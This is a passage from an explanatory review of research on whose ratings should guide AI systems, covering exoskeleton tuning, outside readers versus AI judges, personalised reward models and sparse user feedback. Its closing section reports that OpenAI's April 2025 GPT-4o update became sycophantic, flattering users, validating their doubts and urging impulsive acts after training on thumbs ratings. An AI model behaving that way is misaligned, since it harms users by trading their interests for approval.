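Part of this gap comes from how the settings were chosen. A setting chosen to maximise push will always beat other settings on push, and a favourite will always be preferred. The comparison with unassisted walking is more informative. The favourites slightly reduced push but slightly improved the time ratio. Patients also varied widely, and only seven had usable answers about assistance after the exclusions.

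The clinicians' results show why an expert's opinion can't replace a measured outcome. The device was meant to improve patients' push, but the clinicians' preferred settings added none for the typical patient. The researchers would have approved those settings if they had relied on the clinicians' judgment instead of force plates. Their choices aren't surprising, because video shows movement but not force, and the clinicians' preferences were tied most closely to how the pelvis moved.

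The clinicians' answers about safety, comfort and assistance also largely rose and fell together. The clinicians may have formed one impression of how good the walk looked and used it to answer all three questions, including the one about comfort, which they could not feel. If so, a system that treated the three answers as independent evidence would count the same impression three times.

Choe and colleagues could reproduce most people's preferences by combining three or four features of their gait, but the features differed from person to person, so it would be hard to replace the questions with a standard measurement. The result is also weaker evidence that gait drives preference than it seems, because the researchers had 96 features to choose from for each person and only 25 settings to match.

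All of these results are predictions from a model. Each patient compared each pair only once, and afterward nobody walked with the settings predicted to be best.

### Measuring energy and comfort together

An engineer could combine energy and comfort into one score, but would first have to decide how much comfort a given energy saving is worth. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) avoided that decision by searching for all the reasonable compromises between the two.

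A wearer might have three settings to choose from. Setting A saves 12% of the wearer's energy and scores 2 out of 5 for comfort, B saves 8% and scores 4, and C saves 6% and scores 3. C is worse than B on both counts, so the wearer has no reason to choose it. A saves more energy than B but is less comfortable, so which of them is better depends on what the wearer cares about. The settings that remain after this kind of elimination are called *Pareto-optimal*.

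Three participants each walked in a hip exoskeleton for 24 three-minute trials. The computer modeled energy use with one Gaussian process and comfort with another. Before each trial, it picked a random weighting of the two and looked for a setting that would do well under that weighting, so it explored many compromises over the session. Afterwards, the participants tested three of the recommended compromises. In 17 of 18 pairwise comparisons, the models had correctly predicted which setting would be more comfortable or use less energy.

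One participant was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off, but used the least energy when its help in swinging the leg forward was close to maximum. For this person, a system tuned only for comfort would have learned to give no help.

In pilot tests, people often changed their minds about comfort during a trial, so Janwani and colleagues asked for a comfort score once a minute and let participants revise it. A system that asks after 20 seconds, as Ramella and colleagues' did, may record a first impression that the wearer would have changed two minutes later.

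### Is the wearer wrong, or is the measure incomplete?

When a favourite setting does badly on a measurement, it may be because the wearer couldn't feel the difference. Medrano and colleagues have studied how to measure the smallest change in energy use that people in exoskeletons notice. Taddei and colleagues cite that work when they recommend that tuning systems avoid comparing settings that differ too little for the wearer to feel.

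Accuracy falls gradually below such a threshold. Suppose wearers can tell which of two settings takes less energy 75 times in 100 when the difference is 10%. By CoSpar's formula, they would be right about 63 times in 100 when the difference is 5%, and 55 times when it is 2%. At 2%, energy would have almost no effect on their choices, and even a slight difference in comfort could determine which setting they prefer. Yet a 2% saving might still be worth having over a full day. In such a case, the wearer's problem is more a lack of information about energy than poor judgment, and the breath measurement can provide that information.

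Another explanation is that the wearer felt something the researchers didn't measure. In their survey of the field, *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single bodily measure fully captures fatigue, balance and comfort. The same is true of pain and trust. A stronger current might help a stroke patient push off but also hurt, or make the leg move in a way the patient doesn't trust. Clites and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't survey comfort and stability comprehensively, so they couldn't say how much either had shaped the wearers' choices.

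Gait measures also conflict. Choe and colleagues found that improving some made others worse, and that protecting more measures at once made it harder to satisfy a patient's preference. So a researcher who says that a patient's favourite setting "works worse" has already decided which measure counts. There is a good case for counting forward push after a stroke, because a setting that weakens it could hold back the patient's recovery, but this experiment didn't track recovery.

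Comfort can also affect how much good a device does, since people stop using devices they dislike. If one setting saves 15% of a person's walking energy and they tolerate it for two hours a day, while another saves 8% and they use it for six, the second saves more energy over the day, provided they walk at the same rate throughout. The first would look better in a laboratory test that compared them for three minutes each.

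Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring pain and stumbles and following patients for a few weeks. If the settings with the most push caused more of either, the patients would have had a good reason to reject them. If they caused neither, and patients came to like them over time, the early dislike would look more like unfamiliarity. Janwani and colleagues found a hint of this. The two participants who had never worn the exoskeleton were most comfortable with little assistance, while the one with experience found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. With only three people, though, the difference could just as easily come from their bodies or the way they walk.

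## Can someone reading a conversation tell how it was for the person in it?

When researchers ask participants and outside readers to rate the same conversation, the two groups often disagree. This happens even though a transcript of a text chat contains every word that either side wrote, and so seems to give a reader almost everything the participant had. Companies rely on this assumption when they pay people to rate conversations they took no part in.

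### The same chats, rated twice

Svikhnushina and Pu started with 1,920 conversations that online workers had held with four chatbots. Each worker received an emotion and a short description of a situation, which was happy in half the cases and unhappy in the rest. The worker played someone in that situation for six turns. The worker then scored the chatbot for politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and whether it made sense, and gave the conversation an overall rating on a three-point scale.

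In October 2023 the researchers showed the transcripts to new workers, three for each rating task, and asked the same questions. They rejected a quarter of the assignments because of suspicious completion times or contradictory answers. The readers still barely agreed with one another (alphas of 0.05 to 0.11), and their scores for single conversations correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. GPT-4, given the same transcripts and detailed instructions, reached a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation in the participants' ratings.

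GPT-4 may have done better mainly because its scores were less noisy. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one reader, then

reliability of an average of n readers = n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

With an alpha of 0.11 and three readers, the formula gives a reliability of 0.27. A noisy score can't be expected to correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, which here is 0.52. Dividing 0.32 by 0.52 gives about 0.62, the correlation that readers might reach if all their random errors cancelled out, which is slightly better than GPT-4. By the same formula, an average of 30 readers would reach about 0.55. These estimates are rough because they assume that the reported 0.32 came from averages of three readers whose errors were independent.

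### Ranking chatbots is easier than judging a chat

When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each chatbot, the readers' averages correlated with the participants' at 0.97. Averaging explains most of this improvement. Suppose participants rate one chatbot 0.6 points higher than another, and a reader's score for any conversation is typically off by one point in a random direction. A reader who sees one conversation with each chatbot will rank the chatbots correctly about 66% of the time. With ten conversations each, the averages rank them correctly 91% of the time, and with 50, almost always.

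But 0.97 makes the readers look better than they were. Suppose participants give four chatbots average scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, and readers give them 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 3.0. The readers have reversed the order of the bottom three, yet the correlation is 0.99 because both groups put the same chatbot far ahead. Something similar may have happened here, since the readers' scores clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest. The rank-order correlation was 0.61 for the readers, which could be due to chance, and 0.83 for GPT-4.

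The readers also missed an effect that averaging should have revealed. Participants' ratings depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, and the difference varied between chatbots. The readers' scores showed neither pattern. For differences between chatbots, the F statistic, which is around 1 when there is no effect, fell from 258 among participants to 85 among readers. For the mood of the situation, it fell from 43 to 0.87. If noise had weakened every effect by the same proportion, F for mood would have fallen only to about 15, which is still easy to detect. So the readers seem to have shared a blind spot about mood, and hiring more of them wouldn't have fixed it.

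A company can therefore use readers to choose between two very different chatbots if it has enough conversations, but one reader will tell it little about whether a particular user left a conversation upset.

### What the participants did and didn't experience

The people who held these conversations were only pretending to be in trouble, so not all of their ratings are fully first-person. Their repetitiveness scores are, because they received the chatbot's replies themselves. But to rate its empathy, they had to imagine how a reply would feel to someone who really was in trouble, much as the readers did. Their empathy scores are therefore partly third-party ratings.

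In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a language model plays the person seeking support and then rates how understood it felt by its partner. The rating question is in the first person, although no human took part in the conversation.

Acting might make people easier to read. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two collections of recorded speech in which both speakers and observers rated the speaker's emotion. It measured agreement with a score that works like a correlation but also falls when one rater consistently gives higher ratings than the other. For acted conversations, agreement was 0.78 on how positive speakers felt and 0.56 on how excited or calm they felt. For natural speech, it was only 0.30 and −0.04.

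This comparison is flawed because the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, while the natural speakers rated themselves right after talking. Watching a recording puts someone in much the same position as an observer, which could raise agreement even if the acting itself had no effect.

Real feelings aren't always harder to read. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model estimate how much each passage of speech mattered to the speaker. In natural speech, a model's predictions of how positive the speaker felt agreed with the speaker's own ratings at 0.8 for the passages that mattered most, and near zero for those that mattered least. If this holds for chatbot conversations, readers might judge the feelings of a user in serious trouble more accurately than those of a user making small talk.

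### Users with questions of their own

For *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) recruited 51 people to ask whatever they really wanted to know, while 25 others played an AI search assistant and looked up the answers. The users rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. Nine outside raters, working in groups of three, then tried to rate the conversations from the user's point of view.

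When two raters in a group agreed and the third did not, the user's own rating matched the majority's 48% of the time, the lone rater's 37%, and neither 15%. Some of these splits were only between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", but when the scale was reduced to satisfied or not, the user's rating still matched the lone rater's in 36% of the splits. A model trained on majority votes would be given the wrong label in each of those cases.

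Chu and colleagues then had the raters reconsider their disagreements by reviewing the conversations, seeing one another's scores, writing down their reasons and finally meeting to talk. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another on whole conversations rose from −0.13 to 0.96, but their ratings matched the users' hardly any better. Among the conversations compared across these stages, the raters' median rating exactly matched the user's 33% of the time at the start and 35% after the meeting. When the raters judged which of two conversations the same user had preferred, their agreement with users fell from 77% to 72%.

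The user's and raters' scores differed by at least two points in 33 conversations, and the user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Users most often complained that answers were too short, and a few found them too long. Two complained that the assistant was slow to reply, which is hard to notice in a transcript, and one found its tone aggressive.

Readers and participants can also understand the same question differently. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations between people and two AI models for *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*. In half of them, people talked about an emotional experience of their own, and in the rest they discussed an assigned topic such as the piano. The participants rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the AI's style was to theirs. For 96 of the conversations, three readers answered the same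 questions as if they were the participant.

Participants' own sense of similarity correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation (0.75 for the emotional chats and 0.67 for the others). The readers' ratings of similarity did not correlate significantly with participants' liking (−0.19 and 0.19). Designers would conclude that matching a user's style matters a great deal if they had only the participants' ratings, but that it makes little difference if they had only the readers'.

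The second conclusion is also uncertain, because the same person gave both ratings just after the chat, and someone who enjoyed it may have felt more similar to the AI as a result. Readers and users can also disagree about similarity, as they did over one exchange about taxes. The user started out fairly formal while the AI was chatty, and the user gradually loosened up. The readers rated the pair's similarity 4.33 out of 5 on average, but the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the readers noticed the styles converging, while the user noticed having to adapt.

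In this study's emotional chats, people described things that had happened to them, so these chats are also a small test of whether role-play matters. Readers' guesses about how much these participants liked the conversation correlated with the participants' own answers at only 0.14, compared with 0.32 for overall ratings in the role-played chats. But with 50 conversations, the margin of error includes both figures.

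### Are AI judges better at this than people?

Studies of written emotion offer a simpler test, because the reader only has to name the emotions the writer reported. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and pick the emotions in each from 28 options. Six strangers and five AI models then labelled every post.

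The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reader's labels that the writer also chose, and recall is the share of the writer's labels that the reader also chose.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a writer picks four emotions and a reader names two, one of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.33. In the study, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged an F1 of 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. The AI models averaged 0.40. They were no more precise than the similar readers, at 0.38, but they found 50% of the writers' emotions, while those readers found 29%.

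One writer posted a sentence introducing a pet dove called Toki, with a smiley face, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Few strangers could have worked out those labels from the sentence. The study may also understate the problem, because Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions the post expressed rather than which they had felt while writing it.

Newer models still do better than strangers on most measures, but not all. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a recent emotional event and report what they had felt. Five strangers and six AI models then read each of 500 accounts and judged what the writer had felt. The table compares the average stranger with the two strongest models.

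| Measure | Human readers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming negative emotions (F1, higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Naming positive emotions (F1, higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Error in strength of negative emotion (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Error in strength of positive emotion (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The models often failed to detect that a writer felt hopeful, grateful or inspired. An AI trained on their scores could be rewarded too little for giving someone hope. The comparison may also favor the models, because GPT-4o assembled the accounts from the writers' answers, and the table compares each model with individual readers rather than with the pooled opinion of all five.

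Some checks compare AI judges only with outside readers, not with the participants. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two AI judges and pairs of human readers decided which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. The AI judges agreed with the readers 59% of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 47% of the time. This suggests that the AI judges are good at giving a typical reader's opinion. But if readers tend to miss the same thing, as they seemed to with mood, a judge can agree with them closely and miss it too.

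Numaya and colleagues found signs of this when they had GPT-4o score stylistic similarity. In most comparisons, its scores correlated more strongly with the readers' ratings than with the participants'. The correlation with participants' ratings was weak, at 0.17 in both kinds of chat, but still higher than the human readers' correlations of −0.28 and 0.01.

On this evidence, an AI judge usually comes closer to the person's own view than a single paid reader does, so it is a reasonable replacement for that reader but a poor one for asking the person. The newer studies mostly tested short written accounts, so they don't show whether GPT-4's large lead on chatbot conversations has grown or shrunk with later models.

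### Why readers get it wrong

Readers could misjudge a conversation because they lack context, don't know what the user wanted, aren't trying very hard, or have different tastes from the user. Each problem has a different remedy, but most of the studies above can't show which problem caused a misjudgment.

Missing context includes anything the user knew that isn't in the transcript, such as a long wait for a reply or an earlier conversation. To test its effect, researchers could show some readers a plain transcript and others a replay at the original speed, with the user's earlier chats attached. If the second group came closer to the users' ratings, missing context was part of the problem. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on AI models by adding the writer's own explanation of why the event mattered, who was responsible and how much control they had. This reduced the error in predicting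 the writer's ratings of such factors by only 5% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.2, and it did not reliably help the models name the writer's emotions.

Someone reading a conversation may not know the user's private goal. A person who asks for a recipe may want dinner in ten minutes or a weekend project, and the same answer could suit one and annoy the other. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows one way to supply the goal. Nine annotators played a user who had asked an ambiguous question, and the researchers told them the clear question the user could have asked instead. The user was simulated, so the study had no real person's rating to compare. With real users, researchers could have each person write down their goal before the chat, so the outcome couldn't influence it, then show the goal to half the readers.

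An experiment with counsellors shows how hard it can be to isolate a private goal. In *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), 25 counsellors built AI patients for trainees to practise on, each based on a difficult case from the counsellor's past. They rated their own patient 0.80 points more authentic on a seven-point scale when it followed rules drawn from their feedback. Five of the same counsellors then judged transcripts without knowing which version was which, and saw an improvement of only 0.31. Lack of expertise can't explain the smaller figure. The creators may have noticed a likeness to a real client whom the readers had never met, and describing the client to the readers would test this. Or the creators may have favoured the version that used their own rules, and hiding the version from them would test that.

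Low effort is the easiest explanation to believe about paid online workers, since Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of the workers' assignments. A direct test would randomly assign raters either to ordinary conditions or to better pay, more time and a requirement to explain each score, then compare which group's scores are closer to the users' own. Chu and colleagues came close to this test by making their raters reconsider and write down reasons, which barely helped. But they had no comparison group. Their raters had also been trained from the start, so careless workers might gain more from the same treatment.

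Finally, readers may understand a conversation but have different tastes from the person in it. Researchers could measure this by having many people bring the same problem to a chatbot that gives everyone the same scripted replies, and asking each person to rate the conversation on two occasions. Any disagreement between people beyond the variation in each person's own ratings would be a difference in taste. If two participants who had nearly the same conversation disagree as much as a participant and a reader do, a reader would need to know something about the particular user to match that user's rating more closely. Better transcripts and more careful reading wouldn't be enough.

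## Whose ratings should teach an assistant to suit one person?

An assistant meant to suit one particular user has to learn how that user's tastes differ from other people's. Suppose Maya likes blunt, one-line answers, and four strangers all prefer warm, detailed ones. Their agreement is no evidence that Maya is wrong about what she likes. Adding more strangers helps when everyone is estimating the same thing, such as whether an answer is correct, but here it only gives a more precise estimate of what other people like.

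A single reward model can also fail every user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A model fitted to both users gives the two replies about the same score, so it predicts that each user will choose at random, although both have a clear preference.

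### A shared score plus a personal one

The usual remedy is to split a user's reward into two parts:

r_u = r + d_u

Here r is the score that people in general would give a response, and d_u is how far user u's score differs from it. Suppose the formal and casual replies have the same r, and the first user's d_u is +1 for the formal reply and −1 for the casual one. This user then scores the formal reply 2 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that they will choose it. If the other user's d_u values are the reverse, the chance is 12%.

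Engineers can't learn a separate d_u for every possible response, so they describe responses by a limited number of features, such as length or formality, and learn how much each user cares about each one. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends many parameters that all users share and only a few for each person, so the model can adapt to a new user from a few examples. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the idea to image generation and adds a penalty that keeps the personal part small unless the user's own choices support it.

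### How many ratings does it take to outweigh the group?

In a simple case, the right size for that penalty has an exact answer. Suppose Maya rates several blunt replies. The best estimate of how much she likes them is

estimate = w × (Maya's average) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of ratings she has given, and k is the rating noise divided by the variation between people. Both are variances, meaning squares of the typical spread. Say people's true liking for blunt replies typically differs from the average by 1 point on a ten-point scale, while a single rating typically misses the rater's true liking by 2 points. The squares are 1 and 4, so k = 4. The table shows the estimate if the group's average is 6 and Maya's is 8.

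| Ratings from Maya | Weight on her average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 16 | 80% | 7.6 |
| 36 | 90% | 7.8 |

Once Maya has given five ratings, they count for more than everyone else's combined. The average of n of her ratings has an error variance of 4/n, which falls to 1 after four ratings, the same as the error variance from assuming that she is like everyone else. With fewer than four ratings, an engineer who relied on her ratings alone would do worse than one who ignored them.

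The value of k depends on how much people differ on the question. If their tastes typically differed by 2 points, k would be 1, and Maya's ratings would outweigh the outside raters' once she had given two. People hardly differ on whether a piece of code runs, so k is very large for that question and one user's rating should barely change the estimate.

Ratings are also counted separately for each taste. If Maya gives 20 ratings spread evenly over ten features, there are only two for each, so her ratings get a third of the weight on each feature. The formula assumes that her errors are random. If she always overrates flattery, more ratings will only make the assistant more confident that it should flatter her.

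### Do personal ratings help in practice?

To test this, researchers need many people who have rated their own conversations. The PRISM project recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, rated replies from up to four AI models on a sliding scale, and continued with the one they liked best. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to the person who gave it.

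*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used those ratings to train two versions of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, while the other also learned a short code representing each person's preferences. Two years after the original study, 530 participants came back and talked to both versions, the ordinary model, and one that had a written description of them in its instructions. They didn't know which was which.

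| Version | Chosen for best first reply | Rating compared with ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings too | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled ratings gave about three quarters of the improvement, and personal training added another 1.5 points out of 100. After whole conversations, participants did not rank the personal version first significantly more often than the pooled one. Stale data probably doesn't explain why personal training helped so little, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. The version with a written description did badly largely because its replies were shorter, and a stronger model might use such a description better.

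In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model with a shared part and a personal part for each individual. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 people, half of whom had made at least 225 comparisons. The model predicted these people's choices about 3 percentage points better than a standard reward model did, but setting every personal part to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The personal part didn't improve predictions even for people with at least 250 comparisons.

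With only five comparisons from a new user, the personal part of the model made predictions 1.2 points worse than treating the user as average. Those five answers shouldn't make predictions worse on average if they are weighted correctly, so the model probably gave them too much weight.

The method can find strong personal tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge the method could still miss weaker tastes, or ones the model represents differently.

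An earlier result was more encouraging. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that fewer than ten answers from a new user improved predictions by 10% to 15% over a single shared reward. A separate model for each user did poorly because it couldn't learn from other users. The two studies used different methods, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

Mistakes in preparing the data can also make personalisation look far better than it is. Eldagla and colleagues reused the published code for LoRe, another personalisation method, and noticed that it stored chosen replies as plain text but rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen reply by its lack of brackets. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

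Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal training adds so little partly because people who ask similar questions may like similar answers. A model trained on pooled ratings can then adapt to a user through the question alone, which would leave less for the personal part to explain. If the remaining differences between people were typically 0.2 points rather than 1, k in Maya's example would rise from 4 to 100, and she would need 100 ratings for hers to count as much as the group's.

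### When outsiders guess for the user

Outsiders who have to guess what a user wants may not agree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, agreement between paired readers had a kappa of only 0.19, or 0.30 when both picked a winner instead of calling a tie. The users were language models playing assigned personalities, so there was no real person's preference to check the readers' judgments against.

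In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) paid three online annotators to compare generic replies with replies tailored to real users' past chats. The annotators rated 54.6% of the tailored replies as no better than the generic ones. The users themselves weren't asked to judge anything, and because the prompts came from a separate dataset, they had neither asked the questions nor seen the replies. The 54.6% therefore measures how personalisation looks to a stranger, and Zhang and colleagues say the user should ideally be the judge.

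Outsiders are more useful for checking what an assistant claims to know about someone. In the same study, a language model concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French, and a stranger can see that this is weak evidence. Outsiders can also notice when a reply ignores something relevant the user has said. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), human annotators caught 94.4% of replies that personalised too little, compared with 63.9% for the best AI evaluator.

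*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared a user's rating with an outside judge's, but again the users were simulated. A language model played people such as students and retirees, and asked AI agents to do tasks on websites. The simulated user was given the full task, but the agent received only the user's messages. Afterwards the simulated user rated its satisfaction, and a fresh copy of the same model rated the agent as an outside judge.

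The researchers measured how well each rating separated successes from failures using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. On tasks that required an action, such as sending an email, the simulated user's ratings scored 0.62 and the outside judge's scored 0.56. Once the simulated user had seen what changed on the website, its score rose to 0.76.

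The outside judge had also seen the full task, so knowing what the user needed can't explain the gap between 0.62 and 0.56. The larger rise to 0.76 came from seeing the result, and an outside judge might have improved too if told the result. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the original task. In 138 of the runs that lost points, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review first, and the agent had correctly stopped. The simulated users rated these runs 3.7 out of 5 at first, then 1.9 after seeing that nothing had been submitted. Part of the higher AUC therefore comes from simulated users marking agents down for doing what they had asked.

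Two human annotators rated some of the same runs and agreed more with the outside judge (kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44). A company that chose between the two by checking them against human annotators would have picked the outside judge, which was worse at detecting success.

Simulated users are also a poor substitute for the particular people they imitate. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four versions as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time after reading their real conversations and 32% of the time after having conversations of its own. Guessing would give 25%. The participants weren't perfectly consistent, since the version they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. But averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings correlated with the human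 ones at 0.98 or higher. Like outside readers, simulated users are better at ranking models than at predicting one person's view.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed users of their tool, which reads papers that a researcher has chosen, infers the researcher's interests and writes tailored reports. In 90-minute interviews, 21 people found 73% of the output made for them satisfactory. AI judges that tried to predict these ratings never did better than always guessing the most common answer. The team also reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

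AI judges can mistake a generally good reply for a personal one. In *APM* (2026), an AI judge gave a large model personalisation scores 16% to 30% higher than a small model's, although neither model had any information about the user.

Simulated users may be more useful as critics than as judges. In *PREFINE*, Ueda and Takayanagi (2025) built a simulated user from each reader's past ratings and used its criticism to revise stories. They then had 14 students rate how well stories matched their own tastes, and report that the revisions suited people better.

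### How people test models for themselves

People also differ in what they ask, and an outsider who rates replies to standard prompts can't see those differences. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about "vibe-testing", or informally trying out a model to see how well it works for them. They found that 82% had done it, most often with tasks from their own work or by comparing models side by side. When judging the output, 92% looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for how well it fit the way they work. The volunteers came through social media, so they may test models more than most users do.

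The researchers then automated the process with simulated users and AI judges. On standard coding problems, judges choosing for a simulated beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, in 3% of comparisons. When the researchers reworded the problems as a beginner might ask them, GPT-5.1 won 77% of comparisons. It won 6% when they reworded the problems without a particular user in mind. Real beginners might choose differently, but the result suggests that a rater who sees only standard prompts could recommend the wrong model even if they understood the user's taste perfectly.

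### Thumbs, edits and follow-up messages

Few users rate their own chats in everyday use, although such ratings seem to offer an easy way around these problems. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks. They exchanged about 36,000 turns with it but left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200, or about one for every two people. At that rate, the average user would take more than a year to give the four ratings needed to match the group in Maya's example.

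The people who do respond aren't typical either. Suppose an assistant gives 800 good replies and 200 bad ones, and users rate 1% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones. The company receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, so only 44% of the feedback is positive, even though 80% of the replies were good. The problem can be worse with a single user. If Maya rates replies only when she is annoyed, the assistant learns what she dislikes but not what she likes.

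*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% in real products, with users 10 to 30 times as likely to respond in some groups of conversations as in others. A company can correct for this by weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. But if unhappy users respond more often within every topic, the result will still be too negative.

A complaint doesn't always mean someone is unhappy overall. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes two product surveys in which many satisfied users left negative comments, probably because they hoped the company would fix a problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude may over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

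Follow-up messages are much more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but most don't clearly judge the response. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 82% expressed no clear feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% positive. Some of the negative messages were unfair, such as complaints about a model that had correctly refused a request.

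What feedback reveals about a person also depends on why they are using the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, with conversations from a site where people came to evaluate models. A complaint on the evaluation site may be part of a test and reveal little about what the person would want in ordinary use.

People's behaviour is no easier to interpret than their words. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the version that participants wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated preference only about 30% to 39% of the time.

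An engineer learns more from a user's edit than from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because the edit shows what the user wanted instead. Balepur and colleagues' tool let researchers correct its description of them before it wrote a report. Among other faults, they noticed that it overstated their expertise, which a thumbs-down on the finished report wouldn't have revealed.

A company could also ask users for their preferences or ratings. Participants in PRISM-X gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that learn from stated preferences or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or demographics. If the assistant asked for ratings at random moments and most people answered, the ratings would no longer come only from users with a complaint.

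## When does a user's approval point away from the user's interest?

People sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them, and collecting ratings from more users wouldn't fix this. If an assistant tells Maya that her angry email to a friend is perfect, she may give the reply a thumbs-up, send the email and lose the friend. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people in this way, partly because users had liked it in tests.

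### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained the model, GPT-4o, on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users liked its answers. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, asked experienced staff to chat with the model, and tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The model did well on the automatic tests, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the staff said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the staff's unease against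 the users' approval and launched the model.

OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of the model on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It later said the model had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

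The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI compares versions in these tests by their thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. A good result showed that the training had worked, but was weak evidence that the replies were better for users. The expert testers had in mind the company's written description of how its models should behave, so they could notice a fault that earned good ratings. Unlike many users, they also weren't going through a personal crisis that the model could flatter them about.

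It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought several changes had combined to cause the problem. Its account doesn't describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good, but its list of changes did not include giving up thumbs data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second post, he was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs data this way before, after collecting it for a couple of years. BrainAI Pro's *Optimizing ChatGPT for User Support* (2025), a brief summary of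 an OpenAI post from that August, reports that the company was adjusting its use of feedback to reflect long-term usefulness, but doesn't explain how.

### Why a good measure can be a bad target

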